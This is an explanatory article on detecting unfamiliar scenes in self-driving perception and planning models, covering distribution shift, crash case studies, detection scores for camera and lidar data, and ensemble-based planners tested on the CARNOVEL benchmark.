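# Detecting unfamiliar scenes in deployed driving models and controlling how those models are updated

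## What makes a driving scene unfamiliar to a model

A driving model is a computer program that uses data from a vehicle's cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder that maps the surroundings in three dimensions) to perform some part of the driving task. It may label nearby objects, predict where they will go, or choose the car's path. Engineers adjust the model's parameters, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs fit a large collection of recorded or simulated examples, called the training data. The model usually does well on scenes that resemble those examples, but its output can be badly wrong on other scenes, sometimes with high confidence.

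Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to identify unfamiliar scenes while the vehicle is driving, so that the vehicle can slow down, stop or hand over control before an error causes a crash. Afterwards, developers must decide how to change the model. Both tasks depend on what "unfamiliar" means, and people use the word in several senses.

### From a wrong label to a wrong manoeuvre

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's logs. The software worked in stages: perception (what is there), prediction (where it will go) and planning (what the car should do). The logs record an error passing from each stage to the next.

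Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 mph, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds, it changed her label to "other", alternated between "vehicle" and "other", then switched to "bicycle", back to "other" and finally to "bicycle" again, without ever classifying her as a pedestrian.

The prediction stage predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. Whenever the object's label changed, the software discarded those positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary, and it generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. So for most of the car's approach, the software treated a woman walking across the road as either a stationary object or traffic in the next lane, neither of which was in the car's way.

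The planner therefore had nothing to avoid until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the object lay partly in the car's lane and the planner generated a path around it on the right. At 1.2 seconds a new forecast put the bicycle squarely in the car's path, with no room left to steer around it. The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The car hit her at 39 mph. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show.

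It is unclear how much of this failure was due to unfamiliarity. Training data may barely cover a person on foot with a bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The changing labels are consistent with that explanation, but confirming it would require Uber's training set. Hand-written rules also contributed heavily. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake even when braking can only soften a collision. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues for judging unfamiliar data by its effect on the whole system's decisions. By that standard, a wrong label matters little if the car would have braked anyway.

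### Distribution shift

Each example in a driving dataset pairs an input *x*, such as a camera image, with its correct output *y*, such as the objects in that image. A joint distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs together with its correct output. Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of the training data, P_train(*x*, *y*), differs from that of the data the model encounters on the road, P_test(*x*, *y*).

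Often only a scene's appearance is unfamiliar. Night, fog and a dirty lens all alter the pixels but don't change what counts as a pedestrian. This is called covariate shift, in which p(*x*), the distribution of inputs, changes while p(*y*|*x*), the probability of each output given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists among its causes heavier rain than the designers expected, degrading sensor mounts, and a car built for American roads being imported to Britain.

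Encountering a new kind of object, usually called semantic shift, is a harder problem because a model with a fixed list of classes has no correct class to choose. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on city streets encountering a kangaroo. Semantic shift is not always clearly distinct from changed appearance. For example, a vehicle with a large bullbar or a trailer, which the same review also discusses, is a known object with features that the training set hardly contains.

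The vocabulary is not settled either. Sinha and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in how often known classes appear, as when a pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians, while Hodge and colleagues use it for the appearance of a new class. Both groups also describe "concept shift", in which the relation between input and correct output changes, for example if a new traffic law changed the meaning of a road marking.

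Some scenes are unfamiliar only because familiar objects appear in a new arrangement. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) calls these semantic anomalies, such as traffic lights on the back of a truck or a stop sign on a billboard. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) formalizes the concept, locating the anomaly in the relation "carried on" between "traffic light" and "truck", which are both common. A detector that examines one object at a time may miss such anomalies.

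A scene made up of ordinary vehicles can be unfamiliar to a model because one of them is at an unusual angle. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that it straddled two lanes. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in that position.

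### Outside the training data, or outside the design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate. Leaving the ODD is different from leaving the training data, and Hodge and colleagues show the difference with a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region, W, contains everything the system could encounter. Region C, inside W, is the ODD. Region M, inside C, is the part of the ODD that the model has captured, and it has holes, labelled B, where the learning went wrong.

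Their example is a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market.

- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C. The developer never undertook to handle it.
- A rare sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but outside M. The car is where it should be, and the data were too thin.
- A sign that the model failed to learn because the engineers tuned the training for the best overall score lies in B. More images might not help.

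Simple rules can catch many exits from the ODD, because a map, a speedometer or a rain sensor will detect them. Such rules don't catch gaps inside the ODD. The Tempe car was on a mapped route, within its 45 mph limit and on a dry road, and Uber had not restricted driving at night, so a check of those conditions would not have stopped it.

Real data also doesn't nest this neatly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) worked on a model that finds the runway in images taken as an aircraft lands. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset (about 64%) fell inside the ODD they had set, and they dropped the rest before training. Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. Adding artificial fog or blur to the test images did not change those readings, so the monitor could not detect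 it.

### Scores, alarms and metrics

An OOD detector gives each input or plan a number and raises an alarm when the number is too high. The table explains the standard terms with an invented test of 1,000 camera frames, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are not.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | How unfamiliar the detector rates an input | An empty motorway gets 0.1, a kangaroo 0.8 |
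| Threshold | The score above which the detector raises an alarm | With the threshold at 0.6, only the kangaroo triggers one |
| False alarm | An alarm on a familiar input | An ordinary wet street gets 0.65 |
| Miss | An unfamiliar input that triggers no alarm | A stop sign on a billboard gets 0.3 |
| FPR95 | The false-alarm rate (the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged) when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs | The detector catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 180 of the 900, so FPR95 is 20% |
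| AUROC | The probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one | At 0.9, the unfamiliar frame scores higher in nine random pairs out of ten |
| Average precision | The share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds | At 0.6, 95 of 275 alarms are correct, or 35%; other thresholds give other shares, and the metric averages them |

Misses and false alarms do different harm. Dario and colleagues count a miss as "residual hazard" and a false alarm as "availability cost", because a false alarm takes a working function out of service. Uber's one-second pause shows how far a developer may go to avoid false alarms. FPR95 shows the trade-off at one setting. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing requirements in that form, as a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, instead of requiring "a robust OOD detector".

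AUROC needs no threshold, and random guessing scores 0.5. It can overstate how good a detector is if the detector has picked up on something easy. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tried to predict when a planner's path would end up pointing more than 10 degrees away from a human driver's. The driving command alone, such as "turn left", gave an AUROC of 0.795, because most of these errors happen in turns. Among sharply curved paths, where the errors were most common, every monitor they tried scored near chance.

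A random score has an average precision roughly equal to the share of unfamiliar inputs in the test, which is 10% in the invented one. Average precision figures from tests with different shares are therefore not comparable. Unfamiliar scenes are rarer on the road than in the test, so a smaller share of alarms is correct there.

### Novelty and failure

A model may handle a new scene well and fail on a familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and argue that a monitor should flag whatever lies outside that scope, whether or not it is new. They argue this partly because no clear line separates new inputs from familiar ones. When they doubled the brightness of a set of small photographs, an image classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%. If the brighter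 photographs count as out of distribution, a perfect novelty detector would reject four correct answers for every wrong one.

They also tested how well perfect novelty detection would catch a network's errors. Because they had built the test sets themselves, they could simulate a detector that never confuses old data with new, across 27 datasets and two networks. Even when the new data consisted entirely of new classes, this ideal detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The rest were errors on familiar images. With altered images or deliberate attacks, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many correct answers.

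The evidence above comes from image classifiers, but Advani and colleagues tested driving models. The first was VAD, a planner that works directly from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path strayed more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's over three seconds, or hit another road user when the human's did not. About 31% of frames failed. Novelty scores computed from the planner's internal features predicted these failures at close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526 and average precisions of 0.312 and 0.320. A small network trained to predict failure from the planner's internal planning features reached an AUROC of 0.844, and another reached 0.900 using only the car's own state, the command and the planned path. Novelty scores were more informative on the second model, which maps lanes. The best had an AUROC of 0.729, compared with 0.825 for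 the best failure predictor.

So a detector should predict failure, and for a car that means a wrong manoeuvre more than a wrong label. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026), each of the 112 test scenarios pairs an odd scene with a right and a wrong response, so the scene is equally odd whichever response the car makes. For example, a car should drive past a picture of a stop sign rather than brake for it, but it should not drive on when a charged fire hose lies across the lane.

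A failure predictor is itself a model trained on failures that someone has already recorded. Advani and colleagues trained and tested theirs on the same public collections of drives, so their results give little evidence of how well it would work in scenes unlike those drives, such as one with a kangaroo. A novelty score needs no examples of failure, so it is worth keeping, provided that its developers judge it by the errors it catches.

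The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the standard definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which is data from a different distribution than the training data, but also defines it as inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For driving, the useful meaning of an OOD scene is one that differs from the training data in a way that makes the model's output unreliable.

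To detect unfamiliar scenes, we would like to measure a model's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data and could be reduced by adding more. Uncertainty about how a kangaroo will move is epistemic, because footage of kangaroos would reduce it, but uncertainty about whether a grey smudge in fog is a bin or a child may remain however much footage the engineers add. A classifier's uncertainty about which label to choose doesn't reliably measure epistemic uncertainty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to match the features that separate trucks from cars. The network may also be uncertain about a familiar image because the image is ambiguous.

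### Ways of changing the model

A frozen model keeps the same parameters between approved software releases. Offline retraining means training a new version away from the road and testing it before release. An online update changes the parameters during operation, using data the vehicle has just encountered.

In Phoenix, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup minutes after the first, with the same fault still in its software. Waymo then developed and evaluated a fix, and installed it across the fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. An online update could in principle have changed the software before the second collision, but it could also have made the driving worse without anyone having tested the result.

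## Detecting unfamiliar objects and images in camera and lidar data

A camera network first turns an image's pixels into features, which are lists of numbers describing what the image contains. Its last layer turns the features into logits, one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A detector can compute its unfamiliarity score from the features, the logits or the probabilities, or from a separate model of what normal images look like. This choice largely determines which unfamiliar scenes the detector will miss.

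Researchers developed most of these scores for networks that give a whole photograph one label. The scores are easiest to understand in that setting, and most can also be applied to the individual pixels of a street scene.

### Classifier confidence and energy

The baseline detector uses the network's own confidence. If the logits are f₁ to f_K, softmax gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j),

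and the detector raises an alarm when the largest probability is low. It needs no extra training and almost no computing time. It doesn't need access to the inside of the network either, which Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, consider valuable when a carmaker buys its perception software from a supplier.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, a model with the classes car, pedestrian and cyclist might give one image the logits (3, −4, −4) and another (10, 3, 3), which are the same logits with 7 added to each. In both images, the car logit is 7 higher than the other two, so the probability of "car" is 1 / (1 + 2e⁻⁷), or about 0.998.

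The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed for this purpose, keeps it:

E = −log Σ_j exp(f_j).

The energies of the two images are about −3 and −10, and lower energy means a more familiar image. A threshold of −6 would flag the first image and pass the second, while no softmax threshold could separate them. Loosely speaking, a large logit means strong evidence for a class. The network found strong evidence for a car in the second image, but little evidence for any class in the first, which it labeled "car" only because the other logits were even lower. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

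Energy can also prevent a false alarm. If "van" and "lorry" are separate classes, a large van might get the logits (8, 8, 0). Its top probability is only 0.5 because the two similar classes split the probability, but its energy is −8.7, well within the range for familiar objects. Scoring by the largest logit alone has much the same effect.

Energy therefore helps when unfamiliar images produce weak evidence for every class. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images, since it raises the logit of the correct class and the largest logit dominates the sum. Training tends to have this effect but doesn't guarantee it, because the usual loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. The loss is the same for logits of (3, −4, −4) as for (10, 3, 3), and nothing in it stops an unfamiliar object from getting a large logit.

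In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, softmax, energy and similar scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. The networks were at least as certain about pictures of striped textures as about familiar photographs. They were also unusually uncertain about familiar photographs that contained several objects, as most street scenes do.

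Some developers try to isolate epistemic uncertainty by running several networks and measuring how much their outputs differ. This multiplies the computing time by the number of networks. Li and colleagues also object that adding more data of familiar kinds leaves fewer parameter settings that fit, so the networks may give similar outputs even for an unfamiliar object such as a kangaroo.

### Distance from the training data

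Distance-based detectors use the features instead of the logits, on the assumption that an unfamiliar image will land far from the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarized the training set with an average feature vector μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around those averages. For an image with features z, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

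d(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The covariance matrix sets the scale in each direction. If training features have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, moving 10 units adds 1 to the score in the first direction and 100 in the second.

Engineers need the labelled training set only once, to compute the averages and the matrix. The car stores only those numbers, and each score takes a few matrix multiplications. Lee and colleagues improved detection by combining distances from several layers and by slightly altering each image to make it look more familiar before scoring it. The alteration more than doubles the computing time because it requires an extra backward and forward pass through the network.

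The formula treats each class as a single bell-shaped cloud of points. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption statistically and rejected it. Their detector makes no assumption about the shape:

1. Run every training image through the network once, scale its feature vector to length 1 and store it.
2. On the road, compute the scaled vector of the new image and its distance to the stored vectors.
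3. Use the distance to the k-th nearest one as the score. They used k = 50 with 50,000 training images.
4. Raise an alarm above a threshold that passes, say, 95% of familiar images.

The scaling matters because without it, distances between the features of a standard classifier worked poorly. A drawback of the method is its memory use. Each vector in that test had 512 numbers, so storing them all would take about 100 megabytes at four bytes per number. Sun and colleagues cite search software that handles billions of images in milliseconds, but a car would have to repeat the search for every frame.

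Both methods fail when the network never learned the features that set the new object apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

Irrelevant features also make unfamiliar images harder to detect. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others, and developers can't choose the right directions before they know what the car will encounter.

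### Density models and reconstruction error

A density model estimates p(x), the probability density of an image under the training distribution, and the detector raises an alarm when p(x) is low. Training a density model requires no labels, but it adds a second network that must process every frame. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) describes an early version for street scenes that models the density of a camera network's features instead of the image's pixels.

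A low likelihood, p(x), is a poor test of whether an image is unfamiliar. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that likelihoods alone could not identify the training set or images like it. In its best-known case, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. The paper suggests that the models had captured low-level statistics rather than what the images showed.

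Li and colleagues argue that better density models won't solve this. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and a density model estimates only the denominator. In their example, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, ranks points further to the right as more unfamiliar and has an AUROC of 0.92. Estimating the ratio requires examples of unfamiliar objects, or stand-ins for them.

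Reconstruction methods compare the camera image with a redrawn version of it. In a typical design, a segmentation network labels every pixel as road, car, building or another class. A generator trained on ordinary street scenes then draws a new image from these labels, and a third network marks where the two images differ. If the segmentation network labels a crate as road, the generator draws asphalt in its place, and the crate shows up as a difference.

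A generator may also redraw a red car as blue, so later methods compare features instead of raw pixels. Zhao and colleagues describe a lighter method, JSR-Net, that redraws only the road, though thin structures and poor image quality still cause false alarms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews newer detectors that add noise to an image and measure how well a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise, restores it.

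Shoeb and colleagues consider the running time a key disadvantage, since the method must label, redraw and compare each frame. Detection also depends on the redrawn object looking different from the original. If the segmentation network labels a kangaroo "person", the generator paints a person-like shape in its place, and the difference may be small.

### Training with artificial outliers

All the scores so far can work without examples of unfamiliar objects. Outlier exposure supplies some during training. The developers add a second term to the training loss:

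loss = (error on familiar images) + α × (distance from equal probabilities on outliers),

where α sets the weight of the second term. The network learns to give outliers the same probability for every class, so that low confidence becomes a better alarm. Liu and colleagues do the same with energy, penalizing familiar images whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low.

For driving, developers usually cut objects out of general photo collections and paste them into street scenes from Cityscapes, a dataset with 19 labelled classes such as road, car and person. The method requires outliers and a retraining run, but it adds little or no running time.

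It is doubtful that training a network on sofas and zebras pasted onto a road prepares it for real debris. Li and colleagues took a network that classified keyboards and porcupines, added an "unseen" class, and trained that class on cups and skyscrapers. The network then classified bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice.

The retraining can also make the network worse at its main job. Shoeb and colleagues found that two such methods lowered mean intersection over union, the standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, by 1.6 and 2.5 percentage points on ordinary street scenes. In a test on small photographs, Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure cut accuracy by more than 10% when familiar objects changed in appearance. A car's network could therefore get better at detecting unfamiliar objects, such as sofas, but worse at recognizing pedestrians in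 fog.

One option is to freeze the main network and train a small add-on to detect outliers. This preserves the main network's accuracy, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the two outputs can conflict. The add-on may flag a patch where the main network detects no object, and the planner then has to act on one of the two outputs.

### From an image score to an obstacle on the road

An alarm about a whole image might justify slowing down, but the car can't steer around an obstacle without knowing where it is. Confidence and energy scores are easy to localize because a segmentation network produces a separate set of logits for each pixel. Applying either score's formula to each set gives a map of scores the size of the image.

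Distances take more work to compute. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) describes a method that scores each location in an image by the average distance from its feature vector to its k nearest neighbours in a library of vectors from the training images. With one vector for every block of 16 by 16 pixels, a Cityscapes image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels yields 8,192 vectors. The 2,975 training images yield about 24 million, so a car would probably have to carry only a sample of them.

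Pixel maps produce false alarms along the outlines of ordinary objects because a network's confidence often drops where two classes meet, such as road and pavement. The standardized max logits method adjusts each pixel's largest logit for what is typical of its predicted class, then suppresses the scores at boundaries and smooths the result.

To get from pixels to objects, the software applies a threshold, joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and discards regions that look like noise. Discarding small regions is risky. Shoeb and colleagues criticize two public benchmarks for ignoring predicted regions under 50 pixels, because lost cargo and road debris can be small and still dangerous.

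Newer segmentation networks make the grouping part of the prediction. Mask2Former, the most widely used in this field, outputs a fixed number of masks, often 100. Each mask m_i assigns every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and comes with probabilities p_i(k) for the known classes plus one for "no object". The support for class k at a pixel is

q_k = Σ_i p_i(k) × m_i(pixel).

The RbA ("rejected by all") score is −Σ_k tanh(q_k). If one mask covers a road pixel with a value of 0.98 and has a probability of 0.99 for "road", then q for "road" is 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97. Its tanh is about 0.75, so the score is about −0.75 if other classes have no support. If no mask for a known class has a high value on a mattress lying in the lane, every q is close to 0 there, and the score is close to 0, its maximum. Because masks tend to follow whole objects, the score map is less fragmented than one built pixel by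 pixel.

RbA can be trained without outlier examples, although including them improves it. It fails when a mask for a known class covers the unfamiliar object with high confidence. Shoeb and colleagues consider several of the leading mask-based methods impractical for real-time use in a car because they use models with about 200 million parameters.

Another approach passes suspicious points or boxes from a first detector to the Segment Anything Model, a large network that outlines the object at a given place in an image. This produces clean outlines and can remove some false alarms, but the model won't outline an object that the detector misses completely.

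### Lidar

A region in a camera image gives a direction but not a distance, whereas lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark. Most of the scores above can also be used on lidar data. A lidar segmentation network produces logits for each point, so engineers can compute softmax and energy scores for each point. A lidar object detector draws a three-dimensional box around each object, so they can compute a confidence or a Mahalanobis distance for each box. The 3D review by Li and colleagues (a different group from the critics of detection methods) lists softmax confidence, Mahalanobis distance and density models among the methods researchers have used on lidar data.

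Lidar data are harder to work with than camera images. Li and colleagues point out that lidar scans are sparse and incomplete, that their density varies across the scene, and that the same kind of object can look very different from another angle or at another scale. A distant car may return only a few points, so it can easily resemble an unfamiliar object. Methods that score the detector's boxes also give no score to an object if the detector draws no box for it.

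A driving system can detect some unfamiliar objects from their geometry, without classifying them. If lidar points rise above the road surface in the car's lane, something solid is probably there. The system still has to predict how the object will move. In the Tempe crash, the sensors located the woman in good time, but the prediction software assumed that "other" objects would stay still.

Camera and lidar data can also be used to check each other. A camera network may classify a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a van as a real person, but lidar measures a flat panel. A thin sheet of cardboard may return few lidar points and still be clearly visible in the image. Li and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of data for safety-critical uses such as driving.

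### Vision-language models

A vision-language model relates images to text. CLIP, the one detectors use most, was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to place matching images and texts close together in one feature space. Developers can therefore define a class by writing a phrase, without new training images.

It may seem impossible to describe an object that nobody has anticipated. One solution is to describe the familiar ones instead. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, do this as a check on Mask2Former:

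1. Take the mask that covers the road and fill in its outline.
2. Treat each hole in the mask as a possible obstacle, and cut that patch out of the image.
3. Compare the patch with 19 phrases for the known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road".
4. If CLIP gives any of these a confidence above 0.8, mark the patch as familiar. Otherwise, give it an unfamiliarity score of 0.99.

The method needs no retraining or outlier data, and it removes false alarms caused by ordinary cars and pedestrians on the road. It can also cancel a correct alarm, because CLIP uses softmax to turn its comparisons into probabilities. An odd object that matches "car" poorly, but much better than it matches the other phrases, may still be classified as a car. Yan and Elger also tried adding general phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road", which can take some of the probability away from "car".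 This clearly improved average precision on one of their test sets and made little or no difference on the others.

Step 1 relies on the observation that Mask2Former's 20th mask usually covers the road. This pattern is specific to one trained network, so developers would have to check it again after every retraining.

A patch also leaves out its surroundings, so a stop sign cropped from a billboard looks like a real stop sign. Models that answer questions in words about a whole image can in principle take the billboard into account. The 2026 scenarios of Adejumo and colleagues, such as the fire hose across the lane, test this ability to use the surroundings. Such models can also misjudge what they are shown or describe something that isn't there.

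Delay is the other drawback. At 44 mph, a car covers about 20 metres per second, so it travels about 10 metres during a half-second check. Yan and Elger call their method lightweight but give no running time. It combines CLIP with the large version of Mask2Former that Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical in a car. Models that write out an answer word by word generally take longer still. It seems safer to let a fast score trigger the first response and use the language model to refine it.

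Speed matters much less for recorded video than during a drive. Zhao and colleagues describe a system that finds unfamiliar obstacles in recordings, tracks them across frames and lets engineers search for them by typing a description. This could help developers gather examples for offline retraining if they can describe what they are looking for.

### What each family can and cannot detect

The tendencies below follow from how each score works, but a particular network may behave differently. None of these families of methods reliably detects familiar objects in a strange arrangement, except perhaps a vision-language model that examines the whole scene.

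| Family | Shifts it can detect | Shifts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Objects or weather that leave the network undecided between classes | New objects that resemble one known class more than the others |
| Energy or largest logit | Images with weak evidence for every class | New objects that produce one large logit |
| Feature distance | New objects and changes in appearance that move the features away from the training data | New objects whose distinguishing features the network never learned, such as dogs for a network trained on cats |
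| Density model | Some changes in texture, noise or contrast | New objects whose low-level statistics look ordinary |
| Reconstruction error | Objects that the segmentation network labelled as background, such as a crate labelled "road" | New objects that the generator redraws convincingly; blur can also cause false alarms |
| Outlier training | New objects similar to the artificial outliers | New objects unlike them |
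| Mask-based scores | Objects that no mask for a known class covers | New objects covered by a confident mask for the wrong class |
| Lidar scores and geometry | Solid objects of unusual shape, including at night | Small or distant objects with few points, and anything unusual only in its colour or markings |
| CLIP check on patches | Objects that match none of the listed phrases | Objects that match one phrase by default, and known objects in the wrong place |

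## Detecting unfamiliar situations from predicted motion and planned trajectories

A roundabout has the same kinds of asphalt, kerbs, lane markings and cars as the ordinary crossroads on which a driving model was trained. A camera network can label them all correctly, and a detector that scores objects or pixels may raise no alarm. The planner can still choose a path straight over the central island, because the road ahead always continued straight or turned at a right angle in its training data.

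Motion can be unfamiliar in the same way. The pickup that two Waymo cars hit in Phoenix was an ordinary vehicle, but the software mispredicted where it would go. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) gives the example of a snow-covered junction. Snow changes road grip, visibility and how other drivers behave, so a predictor trained in normal conditions may produce plausible forecasts that are badly wrong. A planner acts on those forecasts, and a check of the camera image may not catch the error. Hodge and colleagues therefore say that OOD detection should identify unsafe predictions and plans, and that the levels at which it must work include interactions between road users.

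### Disagreement between planning models

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a detector into the planner itself. Their method, robust imitative planning, learns from recordings of expert driving. Call the sensor data *x* and a plan *y*, where a plan is a list of the car's future positions s₁ to s_T. A network with parameters θ gives each plan a likelihood, which is high if an expert would probably drive that way:

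q(y|x; θ) = Π_t N(s_t; μ_t, Σ_t).

At each step, the network uses the sensor data and the earlier positions in the plan to compute a Gaussian distribution for the next position, with mean μ_t and covariance Σ_t. The plan's log-likelihood, log q(y|x), is the sum of the log densities at each step, so it drops wherever the plan strays from the predicted position.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded expert plans as likely as possible. Many parameter settings fit the recordings about equally well. They produce similar outputs on scenes like the recorded ones, because the data constrain them there, but they can disagree about a roundabout if the recordings contain none. The spread of their outputs therefore measures epistemic uncertainty.

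In principle, Bayesian statistics gives the probability of every parameter setting in light of the data. For a large network nobody can compute this exactly, so Filos and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble of K networks. Each starts from different random parameters and trains on its own random resample of the recordings. The unfamiliarity score of a plan is the variance of its log-likelihood across the ensemble:

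u(y) = Var_k [log q(y|x; θ_k)].

The car also needs a path to follow, and the ensemble helps to choose one. For each candidate plan, the worst-case rule takes the lowest log-likelihood that any of the networks gives it, then picks the plan for which this lowest value is highest:

y* = argmax_y min_k log q(y|x; θ_k).

The full version adds a term that favours plans ending near the destination. Here is an invented example with three plans and three models, for a car approaching its first roundabout in a country that drives on the right.

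| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest value | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Left, against the traffic | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Slow down and follow the curve | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 | 0.2 |

The car would drive over the island if it used only model 1, and turn into oncoming traffic if it used only model 2. Under the worst-case rule, it follows the curve instead, because each of those two plans scores −9 under at least one model.

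Filos and colleagues also tested a rule that averages the log-likelihoods across the models. It picks the curve here too, but it is less cautious. If the island plan's log-likelihood were −1 under models 1 and 3 and −7 under model 2, its average would be −3, slightly better than the curve's −3.3, and the car would drive over the island. The worst-case rule would still pick the curve.

The variance is calculated for a plan, not for the scene as a whole. At the same roundabout, a plan to cross the island scores 12.7 and a plan to follow the curve scores 0.2. This is useful for driving because an odd scene needs no alarm if the car is going to handle it well. But the score measures only disagreement between the models, so if all three had given the island plan −1, the variance would have been zero.

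### The CARNOVEL tests

To test the method, Filos and colleagues created the CARNOVEL benchmark in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained every planner on drives by the simulator's autopilot in a single town, then ran it on types of road absent from those drives. A run counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation. The single-model baseline used the same kind of likelihood network without an ensemble. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors.

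| Task | Single model | Ensemble, best case | Ensemble, average | Ensemble, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at unusual angles (70 runs) | 74 ± 11 | 69 ± 9 | 84 ± 14 | 87 ± 14 |
| Busy town (110 runs) | 47 ± 15 | 51 ± 21 | 65 ± 23 | 63 ± 5 |
| Hills (40 runs) | 70 ± 11 | 75 ± 0 | 98 ± 8 | 88 ± 13 |
| Roundabouts (50 runs) | 20 ± 9 | 6 ± 10 | 38 ± 6 | 42 ± 6 |

On roundabouts, the averaging rule succeeded in 38% of runs and the worst-case rule in 42%, against 20% for the single model. That gain is well outside the standard errors, but the gain on unusual turns is not. The best-case rule also uses an ensemble, but it uses the highest rating any network gives a plan, and it succeeded in only 6% of roundabout runs. The benefit therefore came from combining the networks cautiously rather than from merely having several.

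These results are from 2020, and a car that fails at most roundabouts is not fit for the road. They do show that a planner can do well on an ordinary test and still fail on unfamiliar layouts. Filos and colleagues report that the single-model planner and another earlier method had completed almost 100% of a standard CARLA test in a second town, but completed only 20% and 8% at roundabouts.

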